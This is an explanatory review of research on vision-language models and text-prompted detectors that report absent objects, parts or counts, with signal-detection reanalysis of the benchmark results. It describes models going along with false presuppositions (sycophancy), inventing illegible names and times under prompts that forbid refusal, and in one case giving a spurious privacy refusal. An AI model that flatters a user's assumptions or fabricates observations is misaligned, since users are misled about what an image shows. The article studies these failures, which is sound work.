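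Two open-vocabulary detectors had a different problem. One of them, OWLv2, correctly reported nothing on 83.8% of the edited photographs at its default threshold, but found the part in only 47.4% of the originals. When the researchers lowered the threshold until it found 80.5% of the parts, its correct rejections fell to 41.5%. It separated edited photographs from originals far less well than Claude or Gemini did, with an AUC of 0.71, equivalent to a d' of about 0.8. In one case it labelled the bubbler hole of a drinking fountain as the missing drain hole.

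### Detector results, image tools and longer reasoning

Guo and colleagues tried three ways to correct the VLMs' answers. In the first, they inserted a simulated detector result into the conversation, always listing the part as not detected, with low confidence. When this came before the model's answer, the share of correct answers rose for nine of the ten models. Claude went from 44.1% to 57.6%, and Qwen 3.5 Flash from 47.5% to 64.4%. When it came after a first answer, Claude reached only 48.3% on its second attempt. Qwen 3.5 Plus did much better with the late result, going from 48.3% to 73.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 82.2%, the highest score in the study.

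The researchers interpret the remaining errors as resistance to correction. Another explanation is that the message was ambiguous, because "not detected, low confidence" could mean that the detector was unsure. Real detectors also miss many parts that are present. At its default threshold, OWLv2 reported nothing for 83.8% of the missing parts but also for 52.6% of the parts that were present, so a "not detected" result from it should raise the odds of absence by a factor of only about 1.6. A model would be right to treat such a result as weak evidence. The researchers also did not test the message with the original photographs, where a model that relied on it would wrongly report visible parts as missing. Without that positive control, the gains could come from better discrimination between present and missing parts or from a greater tendency to answer "not visible".

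In the second attempt, three models had tools to crop images, adjust their brightness and contrast, and convert them to black and white. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 70.3% to 75.2% and Qwen 3.5 Flash from 47.5% to 51.7%, while Qwen 3.5 Plus stayed at 48.3%. In one failure, a model cropped an image to the tail of an aircraft. The crop clearly showed that the horizontal stabiliser was missing, but the model concluded that cropping had cut it off.

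More reasoning didn't help either. GPT-5.2 gave the correct answer on 65.3% of trials with no reasoning, 66.1% with low effort and 57.6% at the highest setting. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant (p = 0.174). Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the error is built into the model and does not depend on reasoning. But each percentage is based on 118 photographs and has a margin of error of about nine points, so the test could easily miss a moderate effect in either direction. "Hard to see" answers also rose from 8.5% with no reasoning to 22.0% at the highest setting, while "clearly visible" answers fell from 26.3% to 20.3%.

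The researchers describe the test as a way to show that the problem exists, not to rank models, and say that larger and more varied tests are needed to establish how common it is. They chose the photographs by hand, and the edits may have left traces of the removed parts. All ten models reported the part in over 93% of the originals, but none recognised its absence in much more than three quarters of the edited versions. The size of this gap seems to be the result least likely to change.

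### Counting the usual number of parts

The expectation about parts also affects counting. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, ICLR 2026) tested five VLMs from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, on altered pictures of familiar things, such as a bird with a third leg or an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Average accuracy was 17.05% across seven types of image and 2.12% for animal legs. In 75.70% of cases, the models gave the answer that would have been right for the normal version. If they were simply bad at counting, their errors would have been spread over other numbers.

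The same models scored 100% on unaltered pictures. That score is little evidence of how well they perceive images, because a model can correctly answer that a chicken has two legs without examining the legs in the picture.

Most of these errors are not fabricated detections. A model that counts four legs on a five-legged puma has missed a leg. The chess images come closer to testing for fabrication. The researchers removed or replaced one piece, and a model that counts 32 pieces on a board with 31 has reported one too many. Average accuracy on those images was 26.25%. In both kinds of error, the model answers from the usual version of the object rather than the one in the image.

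Some evidence suggests that the error arises after the VLMs' image encoders, the components that turn a picture into numbers for the language model. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the encoders' output, and it answered the leg question correctly 95.26% of the time. The output therefore contained information about the extra leg that the later stages failed to use. The lamp experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B supports the same conclusion. Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14%, which suggests that recognising the familiar subject triggers the familiar answer. For the animals, though, this step also involved cropping, which may have made the legs easier to count.

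As the models reasoned longer, accuracy rose to about 40% and then declined. The models chose how long to reason, so the decline may only mean that they spent longest on the hardest questions. Access to image tools raised o4-mini's accuracy from 23.18% to 25.08%, and it used them on fewer than a third of the questions.

### Captions that leave out what is absent

Captions may strengthen both expectations because they rarely mention what is missing. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT made this point to Zewe in *Study shows vision-language models can’t handle queries with negation words*, noting that nobody would caption a picture of a dog jumping over a fence by adding that there are no helicopters. Similarly, a photograph of a table without chairs probably has the caption "a wooden table", which would do little to teach a model that the chairs are absent.

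*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP and related models, which match images with captions and do not write answers. Each model had to choose which of four captions, such as "This image includes a cat but not a dog", fitted a picture. The best model scored 39% on COCO photographs, where guessing would score 25%. On another set of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct caption only named objects that were present, and 3% when it only named an object as absent. CLIP gave "a dog" and "no dog" nearly the same internal representation.

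The researchers then retrained CLIP on about 30 million captions that described objects as absent. Accuracy on the four-caption test rose from 39.2% to 47.3%, and to 54.4% when the training also included multiple-choice exercises, so even the best retrained model still chose the wrong caption more than 40% of the time. Searches such as "a beach with no people" also improved, and the right image appeared among the top five results for 57.8% of queries, up from 48.0%. But further training on the same images with their ordinary captions had already raised that figure to 54.5%, so the negated captions account for only about a third of the gain. The version trained with multiple-choice exercises did slightly worse than the original CLIP on ordinary searches (54.2% against 54.8%).

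These results support the idea that captions matter, but they concern a different error. A model that ignores "no" in the phrase "no dog" has misread the text, but it may still be able to tell that a picture contains no dog. *NegVQA* (2025) also tested reading, and found that 20 VLMs that answer questions had trouble with negation. The fine-tuning experiments on PaliGemma and Qwen3-VL-8B are more direct evidence that examples of absence help. After training on photographs in which an expected object was missing and the correct answer was "no", both models made fewer false reports on new photographs. Training on missing parts has less support so far. Guo and colleagues tested NegAwareQwen-27B, which was fine-tuned on pictures where the missing part was easy to notice, and it answered correctly for only 42.5% of their edited photographs.

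## Expectations supplied by the prompt

The wording of a question can add to the expectations a model has already learned. "What colour is the chair?" assumes that there is a chair. Such an assumption is called a *presupposition*. If the photograph shows no chair and the model answers "brown", it has fabricated a detection, even though the user never asked whether a chair was there.

Prompts differ in how much they assume. Here are five, from least to most, for a photograph without a chair:

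| Prompt | What it assumes | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the image. | Nothing about chairs | A description with no chair in it |
| Is there a chair? | Nothing, but it names the object | "No" |
| Find the chair. | There is a chair to find | "There is no chair" |
| What colour is the chair? | There is a chair and its colour is visible | "There is no chair" |
| Name the colour of the chair. Do not refuse or explain. | There is a chair, and only a colour will do as an answer | None that obeys the instruction |

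The correct reply becomes less cooperative further down the list. "No" is one of the two expected answers to a yes-or-no question. "Find the chair" and "What colour is the chair?" require the model to correct the user, and the last prompt requires it to disobey. Even the yes-or-no question isn't quite neutral, because it names the object. In the lamp experiment, naming the object seemed to be enough to affect LLaVA-1.5-7B's internal activity.

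Leading questions affect people too. Wang and colleagues trace the idea behind PVFH-Bench to psychologist Elizabeth Loftus's 1975 study of eyewitness reports. In their summary, a question that presupposed an object made people more likely to say later that they had seen it, even if it had been absent. The question may have altered the memory an eyewitness answers from, but a VLM still has the picture when it answers, so the same wording may mislead it for a different reason.

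### Plausible objects and presupposing questions

HalluScope, a benchmark from April 2026, compares the effect of a suggestive scene with that of a question that contains an assumption. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (*When Prompts Override Vision*, 2026) built it from two sets of 3,000 COCO photographs. The candidate objects came from COCO's human labels in one set and from Florence-2, an object detector, in the other.

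For each photograph the researchers needed an absent object that suited the scene. They measured how strongly two objects a and b go together by their *pointwise mutual information* (PMI):

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

P(a) is the share of images that contain object a, and P(a, b) is the share that contain both a and b. If the two objects appear together as often as they would by chance, the ratio is 1 and the PMI is 0. In the last section's invented training set, tables appear in 10% of the photographs, chairs in 13.5% and both in 9%. The ratio is 0.09/0.0135 = 6.67, so the PMI is about 1.9 with natural logarithms. The researchers set the PMI to 0 for objects that never appear together.

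A candidate object c then gets a score for the whole scene, which is the sum of its positive PMIs with every object s in the picture:

score(c) = Σ max(PMI(c, s), 0)

One photograph of a baseball game contained a belt, sunglasses, a baseball bat, a person and a chair. The ten highest-scoring candidates included a baseball player, a baseball cap, a baseball glove and a power outlet. The cap scored highest among the candidates that the researchers' checks found to be absent, so they used it as the plausible absent object. They used the bat as the present object because it had the highest PMI with the cap, and a statue as the random absent object. They then asked the model three yes-or-no questions, one each about whether the picture showed the bat, the statue and the cap. A fourth question, about which logo was on the cap, presupposed that the cap was there.

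The correct answer to the last question is that there is no cap. On the set with COCO's own labels, the five VLMs had these accuracies:

| Model | Present object | Random absent object | Plausible absent object | Plausible absent object, presupposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6% | 94.1% | 64.9% | 41.6% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5% | 85.6% | 61.2% | 29.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5% | 97.9% | 86.8% | 59.3% |
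| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0% | 97.2% | 81.5% | 64.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8% | 91.1% | 54.6% | 6.3% |

For the plain questions, the false-positive rate is 100% minus the accuracy on absent objects. InternVL3.5-8B had a false-positive rate of 5.9% for random objects and 35.1% for plausible ones. Combined with its hit rate of 98.6%, these rates give a d' of about 3.8 for random objects and 2.6 for plausible ones. The lower value is the fairer measure of discrimination because the bat suits the scene about as well as the cap does, so a model can't score well on that pair by saying yes to whatever suits a baseball game.

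Every model did even worse when the question presupposed the plausible object. The drop ranged from 17 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 48 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the results on the Florence-2 set were similar. Some of the drop may come from the answer format, because the plain questions ended with an instruction to answer just yes or no, while the presupposing ones allowed any reply.

The grading could have hidden some errors. GPT-5-mini, a language model from OpenAI, read each reply to a presupposing question and judged whether it implied that the object was present. Its instructions listed the reply and the object's name as inputs, but not the question. It was also instructed to treat unclear cases as "not present", which counted as correct. A one-word reply such as "red" to a question about the absent chair's color could therefore be graded as correct.

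The labels favour Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the models tested. An object counted as absent if Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, found no match for it. If the detector's result was uncertain, Qwen2-VL-7B decided the label. Some objects that Qwen2-VL-7B wrongly labelled as present would therefore have dropped out of the test, which may be why it had the best score on plain questions about plausible but absent objects.

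The baseball example also shows that an object that is plausible in a scene can be easy to confuse with something else there. The object detector first reported a cap in that photograph, but the later checks removed it. Something in the picture presumably looked like a cap, perhaps a batting helmet.

### Training a model to reject false presuppositions

Khayatan and colleagues also tried to train the error away. Their method, HalluVL-DPO, is a form of *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. For an answer y to a prompt x, let

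r(y) = log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π₀ is the probability that the original model gives to the answer and π is the probability under the model in training. A positive r means that training has made the answer more likely. The loss for one pair is

L = −w log σ(β[r(chosen) − r(rejected)])

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant the researchers set to 0.1. At the start, both values of r are 0 and the loss is 0.69w. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The weight w depends on how much the two answers differ. In one pair with the highest weight, the chosen answer says there are no high heels in the picture, while the rejected answer assumes there are.

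The model being trained wrote most of the answers itself, with a hint from the researchers about which objects were present or absent. A correct hint produced the chosen answer, and a false hint produced the rejected one. An image generator made the pictures. Each model trained on 20,000 examples, which covered questions with true or false presuppositions, plain yes-or-no questions and requests for descriptions.

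The training worked well on presupposing questions. Averaged over the two sets of photographs, the share of false presuppositions that Qwen2-VL-7B rejected rose from 58.0% to 82.8%, and its accuracy on plain questions hardly changed. LLaVA-1.5-7B went from 5.9% to 84.7%. Its accuracy on plausible absent objects in plain questions also rose, from 58.5% to 81.3%, but it found fewer of the objects that were present. Converting the published accuracies into d' and c shows what happened on the plain questions:

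| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Hit rate | False-positive rate, plausible objects | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.9% | 41.5% | 1.85 | −0.71 |
| HalluVL-DPO without weights | 87.4% | 23.5% | 1.87 | −0.21 |
| HalluVL-DPO with weights | 84.3% | 18.7% | 1.89 | −0.06 |
| Trained only on 9,000 pairs with the clearest contrast | 74.7% | 11.1% | 1.89 | +0.28 |

The sensitivity is almost the same in all four rows, while the criterion moves steadily towards no. On these questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B became more likely to say an object was absent, but no better at telling whether it was there. Raising the cut-off for saying yes would have had the same effect without any training.

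HalluScope can't show whether this also happened with presupposing questions, because it has none about objects that are present. CP-Bench, an older benchmark that Khayatan and colleagues also used, has 750 questions with a true presupposition and 750 with a false one. On these, Qwen2-VL-7B rejected 19.2% of the false presuppositions before training and 75.0% after. Its acceptance of true presuppositions fell from 88.0% to 69.6%, so the trained model failed to confirm about 30% of the objects that were there. Its sensitivity still improved, from a d' of about 0.3 to 1.2. LLaVA-1.5-7B's acceptance of true presuppositions fell from 100% to 72.4%. Someone who uses such a model to look for cracks in a bridge might not accept more missed cracks in exchange for fewer false detections.

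Training also reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions that named an absent object, from 53% to 14.8% on 500 COCO photographs. Caption length can distort this measure, because a shorter caption has fewer chances to be wrong. When only one description in each training pair was made with a hint, the model's captions became more than 70% shorter, so the researchers added pairs in which the chosen and rejected descriptions had similar lengths.

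### Confusable objects and presupposing questions

PVFH-Bench, from October 2026, combines a presupposing question with a confusable object. Wang and colleagues wrote four questions for each of its 258 photographs. Two are the plain questions described earlier, one about a present object, such as a newspaper, and one about an absent look-alike, such as a magazine. The other two presuppose an absent object, either the look-alike or an object that another prompt generated without regard to resemblance, which serves here as the random object.

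The presupposing questions ask about position or size, such as whether the magazine is mainly in the upper or the lower half of the picture. All eight templates offer two options, and neither is right. Because the questions force a choice as well as presupposing the object, they are more restrictive than "What colour is the chair?" but less restrictive than a demand that rules out "none".

A reply counted as correct if it rejected the object or declined to choose. The published averages cover 15 rows of results, because five of the ten models appear twice, with and without a reasoning mode. The other columns below separate the two modes:

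| Question | All 15 rows | Ten models, no reasoning | Five models, no reasoning | Same five, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, confusable object | 77.78% | 76.05% | 79.30% | 81.24% |
| Presupposing, random object | 72.76% | 71.94% | 84.65% | 74.42% |
| Presupposing, confusable object | 43.51% | 45.19% | 60.93% | 40.16% |

The models differed widely on the combined question. Without reasoning, Qwen3.5-Plus rejected the object in 74.81% of cases and Gemma-3-4B-IT in 1.94%. Qwen3.5-Plus may have had an advantage because it had also selected the pairs of objects, and so had already judged each look-alike to be absent. A person who checked a sample of the labels agreed with 99.1% of those for absent look-alikes.

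Reasoning helped slightly with the plain question but did a lot of harm with the combined one, where Qwen3.5-Plus dropped from 74.81% to 36.82%. Longer reasoning did not help with missing parts in MissingBench-Verified either, but in this test the effect of reasoning depended on the wording and the model. On presupposing questions about random objects, Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 81.40% to 87.21% with reasoning, while Qwen3.5-Plus fell from 93.80% to 63.18%.

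Two records of Qwen3.5-Plus's reasoning suggest how this happens. Asked where the magazine was, the model noted that an object looked like "a newspaper or a large magazine", then located it and answered that the magazine was in the lower half. Asked whether a licence plate was to the left or right of a street sign, the model correctly concluded that there was no licence plate. It then considered which of two other signs the user might have mistaken for one, and answered "right".

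Replies that correct the user and then give the position of the real object are hard to grade. Seed-2.0-Lite often replied this way, as in "there is no magazine, but the newspaper is in the lower half". This is arguably the most useful reply, and it isn't a fabricated detection. Wang and colleagues used Qwen3.5-Flash as the main grader and had GPT-5.4-mini regrade the ten models without reasoning. The second grader was stricter about these replies, and Seed-2.0-Lite's score on the combined question fell from 68.60% to 54.26%. The overall pattern held under both graders.

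### What a complete comparison would need

Wang and colleagues conclude that a false presupposition and a look-alike are particularly harmful together. The combined score is clearly the lowest, but two harmful factors would produce that result even if neither made the other worse. Measuring an *interaction*, where the combination does more (or less) harm than the two effects added together, requires a score for plain questions about random absent objects, which PVFH-Bench lacks. HalluScope has such questions but has none that presuppose a random absent object is present.

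Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how much the missing score matters. The scores of 77.78% and 72.76% for the separate factors have z values of 0.76 and 0.61, and the combined score of 43.51% has a z value of −0.16. If each factor lowers z by a fixed amount and the effects add, the z value for the missing condition is 0.76 + 0.61 + 0.16 = 1.53, an accuracy of about 94%. A lower score would mean that the factors reinforce each other, and a higher one that their effects overlap. The five models in HalluScope scored between 85.6% and 97.9% on this kind of question, so either is possible.

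Percentage points are a poor unit for this comparison, because two conditions near 100% can differ greatly in difficulty but only slightly in score. Measured this way, the combination looks worse than the sum of its parts whatever the missing score is, since even a missing score of 100% would predict a combined score of 50.5%, which is above the actual 43.51%.

A complete design would use both wordings with four kinds of object. The table shows which benchmark already covers each combination:

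| Object | Plain question | Presupposing question |
|---|---|---|
| Present | HalluScope, PVFH-Bench | CP-Bench |
| Absent, random | HalluScope | PVFH-Bench |
| Absent, suits the scene | HalluScope | HalluScope |
| Absent, resembles something in the picture | PVFH-Bench | PVFH-Bench |

One benchmark's scores can't fill the gaps in another's, because their photographs, models and graders differ. A tester would have to ask all eight questions about the same photographs, each in a new conversation so that earlier questions can't influence later answers. Both wordings would need the same reply format, and people would need to check that the absent objects really are absent. The questions about present objects would supply a hit rate for each wording, without which a model that rejects every presupposition would look perfect.

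### Pressure to answer

A user can also insist on an answer. Jiang, Hong and colleagues tested this in *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (April 2026) with Ghost-100, a set of 800 generated images. In 600 of them, the model has to read a name or a time that is illegible, blank or otherwise impossible to determine. In the other 200, the scene or a person's actions suggest an object that is missing, and the model has to say whether it is present. Nine open vision-language models answered five versions of the question about each image, from a mild request to a strict order.

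For the name on a badge, the mildest prompt asks whether the name is clearly visible. The next asks the model to try to transcribe it, and the strictest orders the model to provide it "without refusal, explanation, or deviation". The prompts differ in task as well as tone, because the mildest is a yes-or-no question and the others ask for the text itself.

On the 200 images with missing objects, several models made almost no false reports at any level of pressure, though the same models often invented names and times. Some models made the most errors at intermediate pressure. The researchers describe these object results only in words, without separate percentages. At the strictest level, by contrast, most models invented a time for nearly every unreadable clock.

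The object-detection results do not establish that pressure has little effect. At the two strictest levels, the object questions included an instruction to mark the object as present if uncertain. This changes the rule for answering, so a rise in false reports at those levels might reflect obedience to the instruction. Some models made almost no errors, but Ghost-100 contains no images in which the target is present, so a model that always answers "absent" would get a perfect score.

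Some of the labels on these images may also be wrong, because not every image passed an automatic check of whether it met its own requirements. The pass rate was 78% for images where a person's actions suggest the object and 87% for those where the scene suggests it. The main results include the images that failed.

The percentages for each level are available only for all 800 images combined, three quarters of which involve reading. From the mildest version to the strictest, the error rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 23.12% to 41.75% and that of DeepSeek-VL-7B from 38.62% to 63.75%. InternVL2.5-8B stayed between 14.12% and 14.62%. Gemma-4-E4B-IT rose from 1.50% to 13.50% at the middle level, then fell to 0.12% at the strictest.

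A drop at the strictest level may not mean that the model looked more carefully. In one published example, a model misread a badge as "NATL GEOGRAPHIC" at the middle level. At the strictest level, it declined to disclose the name because doing so might compromise privacy and security. Any refusal counts as a correct answer, but this one implies that there was a readable name.

The paper's averages also warrant caution. The text gives InternVL2.5-8B an average error rate of 3.42%, but the table gives 14.40%. The table gives Gemma-4-E4B-IT an average of 2.05%, but its 13.50% error rate at one of the five levels would alone make the average at least 2.7%.

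### Deference, accommodation or copied text

TechRadar blamed Gemini's mistake about the dryer on eagerness to please. Researchers use the term *sycophancy* for a model's tendency to go along with what the user assumes, even when the evidence is against it. Jiang and colleagues link it to training on human feedback, which can reward a model for seeming helpful rather than for being right. If sycophancy were the main cause of such errors, more insistent prompts should produce more of them. They did for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and DeepSeek-VL-7B, but not for InternVL2.5-8B or Gemma-4-E4B-IT. This is weak evidence either way, because the prompts differed in more than insistence.

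Another explanation is that the model may have learned from human conversation to accommodate slightly wrong names. People often use them, and a cooperative listener works out what they mean. If someone points to a newspaper and asks you to pass the magazine, you would probably pass the newspaper.

This account fits PVFH-Bench well. A user could easily call a newspaper a magazine, so a question about the magazine has a sensible interpretation. A question about a random absent object usually has none, and the models rejected such questions more often (72.76%, against 43.51% for look-alikes). In reasoning mode, more than two thirds of the errors on the combined question were on photographs where the same model had correctly rejected the look-alike in the plain question. The licence-plate example shows a model searching for such an interpretation. But accommodation doesn't explain errors about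 random objects well. It also doesn't make the reply harmless, because a person who reads that the magazine is in the lower half will still believe there is a magazine.

The text of the prompt may also outweigh the evidence in the image. The most direct support comes from *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (January 2026), which examined the internal workings of three models of about 7 billion parameters (LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro) using photographs of countable objects. The researchers kept the photographs for which a model gave the right number when asked directly. They then overstated the number in a request, for example by asking the model to describe the four waterlilies in a picture of three.

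With two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number, but they gave the false number from the prompt in roughly 20% to 40% of cases. With more than four objects, they gave the false number in up to 80% to 90% of cases. One model described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine. When the researchers asked only for a count, the models were also less confident about larger numbers. Lower confidence in the true number correlated moderately with more copying of the false one for Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro, but only weakly for LLaVA-OneVision. This suggests that text has more influence when the visual evidence is uncertain.

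The researchers then looked for the *attention heads* responsible. An attention head is a small component that moves information from one position in the input to another, and each of these models has hundreds of them. The researchers switched off one head at a time by replacing its output with its average output, and checked how often the model changed from the false number to the true one. They then switched off the most influential heads together, three in Qwen2-VL and ten in each of the other models:

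| Model | Gives the false number, before | After | Gives the true number, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 42.58% | 1.42% | 45.68% | 77.80% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.51% | 3.22% | 37.70% | 70.66% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 64.10% | 10.19% | 30.54% | 70.90% |

Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers had little effect. The models could still count when asked directly and repeat a sentence from the prompt when the task required it. The same heads also mattered when the prompt gave the wrong colour for an object.

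Many of the heads were in the earliest layers, before the model has done much to combine the text with the image. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL use the same language model with different image components, and five of their ten most influential heads were the same. Both findings suggest the error starts in the language part of the model.

The prompts in this study misstated the number of objects that were present, so the results may not apply to prompts that mention an absent object. Switching off the heads changed accuracy on POPE's yes-or-no questions by at most one point. The heads therefore seem to matter when a prompt asserts something false, but they do not explain false positives that occur without such a prompt.

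Finding the heads doesn't rule out deference or accommodation, because a model could do either by copying from the prompt. Changing the prompt could help distinguish the explanations. If the false claim came from a caption or a file name instead of the user, deference to the user should have less effect. If the prompt invited the model to point out objects that aren't there, accommodation should mostly disappear, while a model that copies text automatically should still make many of the same errors. Neither HalluScope nor PVFH-Bench includes these variations.

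## Why some text-prompted detectors cannot answer "none"

A question with a false presupposition can lead a VLM to make a false report, and for some open-vocabulary detectors, the name of an absent object is enough. In *Fantastic Tractor-Dogs and How Not to Find Them with Open-Vocabulary Detectors*, Ruis, Burghouts and Kuijf (2026) gave the detector Grounding DINO a photograph of a golden retriever and the prompt "tractor", and it reported a tractor with high confidence. Dogs don't look like tractors, and a picture of a dog doesn't suggest one, so visual similarity and learned association are both poor explanations for the error. Ruis and colleagues attribute it to how some detectors combine text with images.

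### Early fusion and late interaction

An open-vocabulary detector turns both the picture and the prompt into sets of numbers called *features*. One component produces features for each small region of the picture, and another produces them for each *token* (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) in the prompt.

A *late-interaction* detector computes the image features without any influence from the prompt, and only at the end measures how similar each candidate region is to the prompt. If every region has a low similarity to "tractor", every score is low and the detector returns nothing. OWLv2, which helped to select the images in DASH, works this way.

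In an *early-fusion* detector, such as Grounding DINO, GLIP or LLMDet, the prompt changes the image features before the detector predicts what is in the picture. When the detector classifies the region around the dog's head, that region's features already contain some information from the word "tractor".

Early fusion can help a detector handle descriptions such as "the cup to the left of the plate", because the detector relates the words to parts of the picture as it processes them. Late interaction is poorly suited to this, so replacing every early-fusion detector with a late-interaction one isn't an easy solution.

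### How an absent object enters the image features

Early fusion relies on attention, the weighting mechanism described earlier for VLMs. Each image region gets a match score s for every token in the prompt. The *softmax* function turns these scores into weights:

w(i) = exp(s(i)) / Σ exp(s(j))

The sum runs over all tokens in the prompt. The region then receives a weighted mixture of the tokens' features. The weights always add up to 1, so they show how well a token matches the region compared with the other tokens, but not whether it matches at all.

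Suppose a patch of lawn in the dog photograph has a score of −3 for "tractor", which is a poor match. If "tractor" is the only token, its weight is exp(−3)/exp(−3) = 1. A score of −30 would give the same result. Adding "grass" to the prompt, with a score of 2, lowers the weight of "tractor" to 0.050/(0.050 + 7.389), or about 0.7%. The weight drops because "grass" matches the patch better, even though the score for "tractor" is still −3.

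Real prompts contain more tokens than this. Detectors usually take class names separated by full stops, as in "cat. dog. horse." from *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025), and text encoders often add markers at the start and end. A region's weight could in principle go to a full stop, so the formula doesn't prove that "tractor" must receive all of it. Whether it does depends on what the detector learned in training.

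Ruis and colleagues examined the weights in LLMDet's first fusion layer for the retriever photograph. With "tractor" as the only class in the prompt, almost all the image features attended to it. With "grass" added, the regions that showed grass could attend to that word instead. The false tractor detection usually disappears when the prompt names something in the picture. Adding a second absent class doesn't help, because the detector then reports one of the absent classes.

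Ruis and colleagues hypothesize that the extra "tractor" information leads to a high confidence score because a later stage sets the confidence according to each class's share of the information in a region. "Tractor" would have a small share when competing with "grass", but the largest share when it has no competitor. They connect this to training, where every image contained at least one of the classes in the prompt. The detector only had to keep the wrong classes weaker than the right one, and never faced a prompt in which every class was wrong. This account fits the observations, but the published attention maps cover only one layer and one photograph.

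The researchers also checked whether prompts for common objects produce more false boxes than prompts for rare ones. They compared 57 everyday classes with 1,146 others, and both groups averaged 2.3 false boxes per class per image. This comparison tested how common a class is, not how well it suits the picture, so their conclusion that the content of the prompt does not matter goes too far. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro reported absent objects far more often when they suited the scene.

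The image's content also seems to matter. Images with more medium-sized and large objects tended to have more false boxes, though the correlation was modest (0.34) and accounts for only about 12% of the variation. Ruis and colleagues think the detector first finds regions that look like objects of some kind, then gives them whatever label the prompt offers.

### Measuring detectors on absent classes

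Standard detection benchmarks rarely include images without any of the target classes, so they hardly test for this error. Ruis and colleagues built a test from LVIS, a set of labels for COCO photographs covering 1,203 classes. LVIS doesn't record whether every class appears in each photograph, but it lists some classes confirmed as present and others confirmed as absent. The researchers prompted each detector with one class at a time and, when that class was confirmed as absent, counted any box above the threshold as an error.

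They measure the average number of false boxes per absent-class prompt. They call this a false-positive rate, but it can exceed 1 because one prompt can produce several boxes. LLMDet Swin-B, for example, produced 2.4 false boxes per prompt at a threshold of 0.25. (Swin-T, Swin-B and Swin-L are the small, medium and large versions of its image component.) This average doesn't show how many prompts produced false boxes. Nearly all of them might have produced two or three, or half of them about five. Low averages are easier to interpret, because an average of 0.05 means that at most 5% of the prompts produced any false box.

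A detector could reach that level by returning almost nothing, so the researchers combined the measure with *average precision* (AP), which rewards a detector for finding real objects and ranking them above its mistakes. *Precision* is the share of returned boxes that are correct. To calculate AP, a tester sorts the boxes for a class by score, notes the precision each time the list reaches another real object, and averages these values over all the real objects, counting any the detector missed as zero.

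Suppose a set of photographs contains two dogs, and the prompt "dog" produces a correct box with a score of 0.9, a wrong one at 0.6 and a correct one at 0.4. Precision is 1/1 at the first dog and 2/3 at the second, so AP is (1 + 0.67)/2 = 0.83. A benchmark averages AP over its classes.

In the test by Ruis and colleagues, ordinary AP uses only the prompts for objects that are present, so false tractors don't affect it. To account for these false detections, the researchers raised the threshold until the prompts for absent classes produced no more than a chosen number of false boxes, then recalculated AP from the remaining boxes. In the dog example, if the threshold has to rise to 0.5, this removes the second dog's box and lowers AP to (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

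These are the results with no limit and with a limit of 0.05 false boxes per absent-class prompt:

| Detector | Design | AP, no limit | AP, limit of 0.05 | Share of AP kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmDet-Turbo | Early fusion | 0.228 | 0.075 | 33% |
| GLIP Swin-T | Early fusion | 0.333 | 0.180 | 54% |
| Grounding DINO Swin-T | Early fusion | 0.396 | 0.098 | 25% |
| MM-Grounding DINO Swin-T | Early fusion | 0.407 | 0.148 | 36% |
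| LLMDet Swin-T | Early fusion | 0.464 | 0.140 | 30% |
| LLMDet Swin-B | Early fusion | 0.466 | 0.125 | 27% |
| LLMDet Swin-L | Early fusion | 0.488 | 0.218 | 45% |
| YOLO-World L | Late interaction | 0.245 | 0.238 | 97% |
| OV-DINO Swin-T | Late interaction | 0.349 | 0.316 | 91% |

All three versions of LLMDet beat OV-DINO by a wide margin without the limit, but OV-DINO beats every early-fusion detector in the table when the limit is applied. Someone who used ordinary AP to pick a detector for security footage, where most frames are empty, would probably have picked the wrong one.

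The table is weaker evidence about the cause, because the detectors differ in more than the stage at which they combine text and image, and the boundary between the designs isn't perfectly sharp. Ruis and colleagues class OV-DINO as late interaction, for example, although the title of the paper that introduced it includes "language-aware selective fusion".

*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), a paper by another group, reports a similar gap in how well detectors could tell whether a phrase applied to anything in an image. It used the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 1 if every answer is right and about 0 if the answers are no better than chance. The stapler test with 90 hits and 30 false positives would score 0.72. OWLv2 scored 0.46, LLMDet Swin-L 0.21 and Grounding DINO Swin-T 0.15. The researchers prompted the two early-fusion detectors, LLMDet and Grounding DINO,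 with 30 phrases at a time after finding that this greatly improved their results. That improvement fits the "grass" example, provided that some of the phrases named things in the picture.

Both measures also penalise a detector for missing real objects. Counting only false boxes would have favoured YOLOE. In the missing-parts test by Guo and colleagues, YOLOE almost never reported a removed part, but it also failed to find the parts in the original photographs.

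### Why a higher threshold is not enough

Raising the threshold removes false boxes, which is how the limit of 0.05 in the table was reached. It also makes the detector miss real objects, which lowered Grounding DINO's score from 0.396 to 0.098. In signal detection terms, a higher threshold changes the criterion but not sensitivity.

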